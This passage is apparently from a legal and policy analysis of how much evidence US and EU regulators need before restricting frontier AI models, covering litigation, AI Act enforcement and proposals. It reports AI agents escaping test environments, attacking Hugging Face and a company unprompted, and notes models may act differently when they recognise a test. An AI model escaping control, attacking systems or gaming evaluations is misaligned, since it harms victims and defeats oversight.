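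In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. Its complaint said the law "lacks any statement of purpose or legislative findings" showing such discrimination, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Under *Beach*, the lack of findings would not matter. It could hurt the state if judges applied a free-speech test, although *Turner* would let Colorado add evidence in court. SB 53 has findings, so its opponents would have to dispute what those findings say.

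The Justice Department joined the Colorado case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination based on characteristics such as race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled on either complaint. The threat of litigation may have contributed, but the governor and other leading Democrats already wanted changes.

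In August the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI in another case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A statement of interest gives the government's view without making it a party to the case.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and Attorney General Pam Bondi created it the following month. Her memo, described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, lists three grounds for a challenge: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. None requires the government to show that a state has exaggerated the danger of AI. In November 2026, the department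 formed another AI task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Claims that turn little on evidence of danger

Under **pre-emption**, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, however strong the state's evidence is. Congress has used this power for airlines and car emissions. But an executive order can't displace a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force is using lawsuits to seek a uniformity that Congress has not enacted. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC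 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that neither theory had yet led to a court ruling.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep rules that are more protective than the federal one. Judges might then need evidence to decide which rule protects people better.

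Vagueness claims depend mostly on a law's wording. Bernal found AB 2013 clear enough at this stage because it follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics. SB 53 may be more vulnerable because its incident-reporting duty depends partly on the undefined phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under the **takings** clause, a company can claim compensation if a state destroys its trade secrets. The company needs evidence of what the secrets are worth, not of how dangerous its model is. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets, so a takings claim against it would be harder to win than one against a law without that protection.

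Evidence can matter more under the **dormant commerce clause**, which limits state laws that burden trade between states. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating development entirely outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's rules for pork from pigs raised elsewhere. A challenger can also argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. A state defending a release ban might then have to estimate how much catastrophic harm the ban prevents within its borders. Judges would find that estimate as difficult as federal officials do, and several justices in the pork case doubted that courts should weigh such different things against each other.

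## EU rules: precaution, proportionality and the courts

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can have a frontier model withdrawn from the EU market, a power that California's SB 53 does not give any official. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had full enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Both courts will look for scientific evidence supporting an order, and the EU gathered most of that evidence after the Act became law.

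### Where the evidence came from

The Commission normally publishes an important proposal with an impact assessment that sets out the problem, the options and their costs. It published one for the AI Act in April 2021, after an internal quality board had rejected the first version. The assessment covered AI systems with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. It did not analyse duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because the Commission had not proposed any.

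National governments and the European Parliament added those duties during the negotiations. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, the governments wanted the Commission to carry out a detailed impact assessment before applying requirements to general-purpose AI. Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties that would apply directly, and the two sides agreed on the current rules that December. The rules became law in 2024 without the detailed assessment. The Act's preamble lists dangers such as easier weapons development and loss of control, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

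Independent experts wrote the code of practice over about ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. It came out on July 10, 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That year the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published technical reports on how to classify general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

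The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's 60 members. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office can refuse. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests.

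These sources are less independent of one another than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the international scientific review, led one of the working groups that wrote the code, and is on the European Commission's list of panel members. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators of OpenAI's Astra, is also on that list. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but a judge should not treat the review, the code and a panel opinion as three separate confirmations.

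### When a missing impact assessment matters

EU courts have often upheld laws with missing or outdated impact assessments. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a company challenged a limit on a metallic fuel additive. The Court of Justice held that the Commission's assessment did not bind Parliament or the governments, which could adopt a stricter measure than any the Commission had considered. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2018), legislators had brought forward the start of a carbon-market reform without a new assessment, and the Court accepted other information from the negotiations. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court upheld a firearms law that had no impact assessment, because the legislators had other studies.

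EU legislators still need some evidence. In October 2024 the Court of Justice annulled a rule that made haulage companies bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks. The Commission's assessment had not covered that rule, and Parliament and the governments could not show they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate.

A developer challenging the AI Act would rely on the lorry case, since legislators added the systemic-risk duties late and without a dedicated study. The two-month period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024, but a company that challenges a later decision can also argue that the law behind it is invalid. The adult website Stripchat made this argument against the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the list of pleas in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), but lost in October.

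The courts would probably uphold the AI Act too. Most of its systemic-risk duties require developers to assess, reduce and report risks, and legislators in 2023 could draw on published research and developers' own warnings. Judges would look at what legislators knew when they adopted the Act in 2024. The Commission therefore could not use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to fill gaps in that evidence, though it could cite the attack to support a new order against a particular model.

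### Precaution and its limits

The precautionary principle lets EU authorities act against a risk to health, safety or the environment before scientists have established how serious it is. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Governments had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass to people. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk.

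The court that is now the General Court upheld the ban. It said authorities need not wait until the risk becomes real, but can't act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must get a scientific assessment based on the best data available, then make a political decision about how much risk is acceptable. They may reject their scientists' advice if they give reasons backed by evidence of comparable quality. In this case, the authorities had relied partly on a new Danish experiment with live rats.

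The judges also wrote that zero risk does not exist, because no one can prove that a product will never cause harm. So a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would not be enough by itself, and the Commission would have to rely on the test results behind it.

The Commission must consider the downsides of a restriction even when it acts as a precaution. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the pesticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed their consequences beforehand, as its own guidelines on precaution require. It is unsettled whether those guidelines apply to orders under the AI Act. A careful official would assume they do and record what users would lose if a model were withdrawn.

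Under the separate principle of **proportionality**, a measure must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. A developer could raise the same objections here that it could raise against an American release ban, such as that similar open-weight models are available.

On complex technical questions, judges look for a **manifest error** in the Commission's assessment rather than replacing its view with their own. They check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria* describes a case in which the Commission had excluded makers of business jets from a list of climate-friendly investments because the jets emit more carbon per passenger-kilometre than other transport. The General Court annulled that section of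 the rules on June 24, 2026. It held that trains and cars are not always real substitutes for a private flight, and that emissions in flight are the wrong measure for the activity of building aircraft.

A developer could make a similar argument if the Commission restricted a model because of its score on written virology questions. The Commission would need evidence linking that score to success in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' trial provides little such evidence.

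### Four powers, from a question to a fine

The Commission can start by requesting information under Article 91, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider can object that a question goes beyond what the Commission needs to check compliance. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information in a cartel inquiry because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a company has to hand over facts and documents but can't be made to admit a breach.

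To challenge an AI Office request for information in court, a provider may first have to show that the request has binding legal effects, because EU courts hear cases only against acts that do. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". For ordinary AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. But Mondaq's lawyers treat requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding, since ignoring one can lead to a fine.

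Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. The provider can dispute the scope of the demand or an expert's independence, and can later challenge the results for any of the reasons that capability tests are hard to interpret.

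The power to evaluate models under Article 92 could change the quality of the EU's evidence more than any other power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No Article 92 evaluation appears to be public.

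Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. The Act does not repeat that condition for the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that it may therefore recall a model without evaluating it first. A court would probably be reluctant to accept less evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard, and the principle of proportionality would give it a reason to require more.

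The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though it can shorten this period in an emergency. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it proves an intentional or negligent breach and lets the provider respond to its preliminary findings. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act's main duties, ignoring a request, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying a measure. The last three are procedural breaches, which are much easier to prove than a failure to reduce a catastrophic risk. Judges review fines more closely than other decisions and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

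### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used the first power within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 others on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

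The Commission soon mentioned its stronger powers as well. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that when asked on September 11 about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

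The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates this to October. In an interview published on November 9, Virkkunen said the questions had gone out the previous Friday. The Scientific Panel contributed some of them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every breakout, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain how they had changed their risk assessments and security. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the companies replied on November 24.

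In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that she had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a company could honestly report everything it knows and still leave incidents out. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for employees and a complaints channel for businesses that build on another company's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). These channels may bring in facts that the developers have missed or withheld.

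Bloomberg reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the Act, and no court challenge to its requests appears to be public.

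The first lawsuit may be about jurisdiction rather than danger. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents out of reach. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is weaker for an unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents. If the companies won on this point, the Commission would lose its best-documented cases, even if it had strong evidence of what the agents did.

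### An order based on a risk that nobody can rule out

Suppose a developer puts a model on the market and admits that it can't rule out the model helping novices make a biological weapon. Officials order the developer to withdraw the model.

In the EU, the Commission would have clear authority, because the Act expressly mentions withdrawal. Under *Pfizer*, it would then have to present a scientific assessment, not just the developer's admission. The evidence an American agency would use for a ban might be enough to show that the risk is more than hypothetical. The developer would respond with the laboratory trial and probably quote Virkkunen, who told dpa that the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a future possibility.

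The order's length could decide the case. A withdrawal for a few weeks while the AI Office tested the model would fit the idea that precautionary measures are provisional. An indefinite withdrawal would be hard to defend as necessary, especially if the Commission had not considered stronger safeguards. The order could still have been lawful even if the tests later showed the model to be harmless. According to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*, the General Court accepted that the Commission could rely on the audience figures it had at the time, although revised figures later put the site below the legal threshold.

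An American agency would face a harder first question, because it would have to show that Congress had clearly authorized it to stop a model's release. If Congress had, the outcome would depend on the statute. The agency would probably lose under a statute like the one in the Benzene decision, but under a precautionary one like that in *Ethyl*, its case would look much like the Commission's. If the Commerce Department used export-control law, as it did against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a court might barely examine the evidence. The Commission has no comparable way to avoid review, and a letter with as few facts as the one to Anthropic would probably fail in the EU courts.

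A developer might still prefer an American court for its speed. Challenging an order in the EU does not automatically suspend it, and judges rarely grant a suspension when the only damage is lost revenue. Pfizer sought a suspension and did not get one, and the judgment came more than three and a half years after governments adopted the ban. The American court that struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk took about six months. The General Court can speed up urgent cases, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so its developer could win the case too late to sell the model.

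## How much evidence to require before acting, and the rules each answer produces

Before judges can decide whether an official had enough evidence for an order, legislators have to decide how much to require. Since 2024, they have heard three answers. Some people want proof that AI adds to a danger before they accept binding rules. Others want rules now, mainly to gather the missing evidence. A third group would restrict models before the evidence is complete, because some harm might be irreversible.

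### Waiting for proof of added risk

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. He accepted new rules for new dangers, such as the worms that spread through the early internet, but thought people had repeatedly overestimated the harm AI would do. Many called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, but he wrote that much stronger models had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. He had also seen no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election.

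These are fair examples of false alarms, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page. By the end of 2026, models had completed a simulated takeover of a company network, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. Much of the evidence that Casado asked for now exists for cyberattacks, though not for biological weapons. He didn't explain how much added risk would justify a rule, or who should measure it. Developers hold most of the relevant information, so a government that waits for proof may have to rely on companies to publish evidence against themselves.

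His firm, a16z, later argued in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that governments should focus on how people use AI. That approach works well when a criminal uses a model to commit fraud, but less well for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the developer was the only user and nobody had told the agents to attack.

Existing law gives developers some reason to be careful. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products don't cause harm. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

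### The veto of SB 1047

These arguments intensified over SB 1047, a bill that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Kohler and Klaus, developers would have had to publish and follow safety protocols, take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down models under their control. Opponents called the fears behind the bill alarmist and warned that it would devastate open-source development. Supporters replied that it mostly wrote into law what leading companies had promised in 2023 and 2024.

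Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted California's approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

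Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, although people often cite his veto in support of waiting for proof. His objection to the threshold was a prediction about models that did not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with his demand for evidence. His point about high-risk settings makes more sense for software that a hospital or employer uses than for a biological attack, which someone could plan at home with an ordinary chatbot. His better argument was that a law based on a guess about how AI would develop could soon be out of date.

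Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that leading AI researchers had helped draft it and that the companies themselves acknowledged rapidly increasing risks. Both men could cite real evidence because they were answering different questions. Wiener had evidence that experts were worried, while Newsom wanted evidence that this law would cover the right models.

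Newsom then chose Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, to co-lead his expert panel. By June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were warning that the cost of inaction could be "extremely high", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The new evidence they cited included a test on which OpenAI's o3 model reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists. In November 2026 Newsom backed a state power to shut models down. The news site CalMatters notes that he is widely expected to run for president, so politics may explain part of the change, but the evidence had also changed a great deal.

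### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments learn through them.

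They propose 15 goals for such rules, which fall into five groups:

- government institutes that study AI risks, and a register of frontier models;
- basic documents on each model's intended behaviour, computing power, security and shutdown procedures;
- risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, plans to reduce the risks, and monitoring after release;
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports;
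- publication of redacted documents, and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety records with its competitors'.

A February 2025 review of six countries and the EU found nine of the 15 goals fully in place in the EU and only one, the government institute, in the United States. American states have since adopted several of the other goals. None of the seven jurisdictions let courts make the comparison in the last group of goals.

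Casper and colleagues give a convincing reason why companies won't produce enough evidence voluntarily. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful when writing about a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. A company that studies a risk thoroughly may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. Requiring every developer to document the same risks removes this advantage of not looking. Voluntary disclosure also tends to leave out failures. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

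Even an accurate record of success can mislead. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every flight carried the same independent risk, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight, at 95% confidence. A regulator could conclude just as little from nine trouble-free model releases.

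Their argument from tobacco and fossil fuels is less conclusive. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, one is from a 1990 paper against drastic action on climate change, and one is from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but sincere sceptics and paid ones use the same words, so the resemblance can't show that the critics of SB 1047 were wrong. It is a reason to ask people who want more evidence what evidence they would accept and who pays them.

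In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which asked for a high standard of proof before "highly committal" measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A later version of the article noted that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not identify those affiliations.

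Casper and colleagues also underestimate what can go wrong with process rules. They say the risk of registering too many models is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible. But required disclosures can raise free-speech problems, and officials may collect reports they have no staff to read. A badly drafted process rule can also miss the evidence it was meant to collect, as California's incident-reporting duty missed the Hugging Face attack.

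Developers might object that disclosure could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because lawmakers found the evidence persuasive. This is a good answer, but it leaves open which findings should persuade them. Without some agreement on that, a government could collect reports for a decade without deciding whether to act.

### Acting before anyone can show the harm

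Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first and expected to use the evidence from them to design more precise rules. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks were "clearly here", mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. He now wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a power to block their release.

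Amodei's evidence is about cyberattacks, but his proposal also covers biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His only claim about biology is that the risks may soon follow. He could defend the wider scope by pointing out that models improve at many tasks at once and that a testing system takes years to build. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it is a forecast that the cyber evidence doesn't prove.

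Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for faster action in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do essentially all the work of developing their successors. He argues that this might become possible as early as the summer of 2027, and that limits must be in place within nine months. If he is right, the evidence that would convince a sceptic might arrive too late to use.

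Wiblin's argument depends heavily on when the next breakthrough comes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic put it perhaps two years away. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, early enough on Anthropic's forecast but too late on his. An urgency law would take effect at once but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. A legislator who can't tell which forecast is right still has to choose one of these routes.

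Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. A company that loses its lead during a long pause may never regain it, and governments don't readily give up emergency powers. Irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for preparations that keep options open than for an indefinite ban. One such preparation is testing a shutdown procedure before anyone needs it.

### From positions to rules

Most of the people cited here agree that a government needs more evidence for a heavier rule. The seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence only before highly committal measures, and Casper and colleagues would accept a lack of evidence as a reason to delay a ban. Newsom wanted safety protocols even as he vetoed SB 1047. Amodei supported disclosure long before he supported giving anyone the power to block models. Casado is the exception because he would add no new duties until the marginal risk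 is clearer.

Their main disagreements are about whether the evidence is now strong enough for heavier rules, and about what should happen when it is inconclusive:

| Rule | What officials must show first | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | Position it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | The developer decides | Waiting for proof |
| Disclosure duty | Developers have useful information | The developer reports and can release | Producing evidence |
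| Independent verification | Self-assessment is not enough | The evaluator reports the doubt | Producing evidence or acting early |
| Capability trigger | The test tracks a real danger | No extra duty until a model reaches the trigger | A compromise between all three |
| Safety case | Releases are risky enough to need permission | The developer can't release | Acting early |
| Emergency halt | A serious threat from a particular model | Depends on who decides while a court considers it | Acting early |
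| Review or expiry date | Nothing extra | Officials reconsider the rule, or it lapses | All three |

**Capability triggers** let people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Transformer describes a version by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain capability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If no model ever reaches the trigger, developers only have to plan and test.

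Most leading developers write their own triggers, but they can also change them. Anthropic removed cyber from its policy's thresholds in February 2026, shortly before its own models became a leading cyber concern. Transformer thought officials knew too little to set the details, so it preferred a law that makes companies write triggers and keep to them, as SB 1047 would have done. But any trigger depends on a good test, and Astra's biology scores showed that a result can depend on how the testers count refusals.

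A **safety case** reverses the burden of proof. The developer must present a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An AI developer could make one of these arguments:

1. The model is not capable of the harmful task.
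2. The model is capable of it, but safeguards will stop people from using that ability and stop the model from acting on its own.
3. The model could get past its safeguards but has no tendency to try.

OpenAI can no longer make the first argument about Astra and cyberattacks, because it has classified the model as Critical. It would need to show that the safeguards hold, but users regularly find ways around safeguards. The argument from the model's tendencies is weaker still, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

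Companies can also write safety cases as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is weak. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to settle whether models double novices' success, so neither an official who had to prove that they do nor a developer who had to prove that they don't could do so with that trial.

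### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Legislators avoided some of these problems by using computing power to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, while California and New York start at 10^26. For most language models, a rough estimate is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. EU law would therefore presume that the model poses systemic risk, but the model would fall below the threshold in both states. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and officials can check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran, so it is much harder to dispute than a test score.

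A compute threshold relies on a guess that larger models are more dangerous, and the guess gets worse over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and fall below even the EU threshold in 2028. As chips get cheaper, more harmless models would also exceed the threshold. Training computation also excludes the computing a model uses after release, even though Mythos Preview got further in simulated attacks when it could use more.

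Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds as perhaps the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well. Their defence is convincing for disclosure rules, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only spends some time on paperwork. If the same threshold decided which models could be released, an error could block a useful product or allow a dangerous one. This difference may explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, a year after he criticised the one in SB 1047.

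The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can. The European Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament, and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model should not be classified that way. California's officials review their definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

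Other proposals add criteria. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Newsom's first panel wanted thresholds to reflect risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", or how far its effects spread. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a capability threshold might follow.

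The financial test exempts small companies, even those with dangerous models. Computing power is most useful for deciding who has to test their models. Officials can then use the results to decide whether to require anything more, and include smaller models when tests or incidents justify it.

### Two proposals from late 2026

According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who assess whether those systems comply with state law. Checking compliance is much easier than judging safety, because an auditor can compare a company's records with the rules, while a verification organisation has to rely on tests and risk estimates that experts still dispute.

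The recommendations that Newsom released on November 18, 2026, would require outside checks throughout training, development and deployment. State officials would set minimum standards instead of each company writing its own. CalMatters reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that they would have 24 hours if a catastrophic risk was imminent. According to Wiblin, they would also have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, a rule that would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

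Two of the recommendations lean towards acting before the evidence is complete. Developers would have to prove that they comply with the standards, and if they couldn't, a court could bar further development until they did. The state could also cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, welcomed the report but, as Wiblin points out, did not mention that cap.

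Alondra Nelson advised on these recommendations and was also one of the seventeen researchers who asked in 2024 for strong evidence before adopting highly committal policy. She may not endorse every recommendation, and her two positions are compatible if she thinks the evidence has become strong enough.

Anthropic's draft federal bill became public on October 16, when Politico reported that the company had shown it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describe the two sets of emergency powers:

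| | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a halt | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Source of the risk | Biological weapon, cyberattack or escape from the developer's control | Not limited to a short list |
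| Who orders it | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| While a court considers it | The model apparently stays available | The model stays off unless a court intervenes |
| Outside evaluators | Registered with Commerce, and developers may pay them | Licensed by the state, which might assign them |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it hard to halt a model, since the Commerce Department forced it to suspend two in June. The suspensions also give it a good argument, because officials acted on national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations calls undefined. Under Anthropic's draft bill, they would have had to convince a judge first. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal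 use.

The draft seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. One option in that framework was to let an agency seek a ban on further releases if a developer had skipped a required evaluation or given its evaluator too little time or access. The draft allows a halt only for an imminent risk, according to press accounts. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, says the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

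### Could anyone meet these standards of proof?

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Commerce Department could still use its power under the draft bill, because it would have to prove a risk rather than actual damage. But the risk would have to be imminent, and none of the methods for assessing models was designed to show that.

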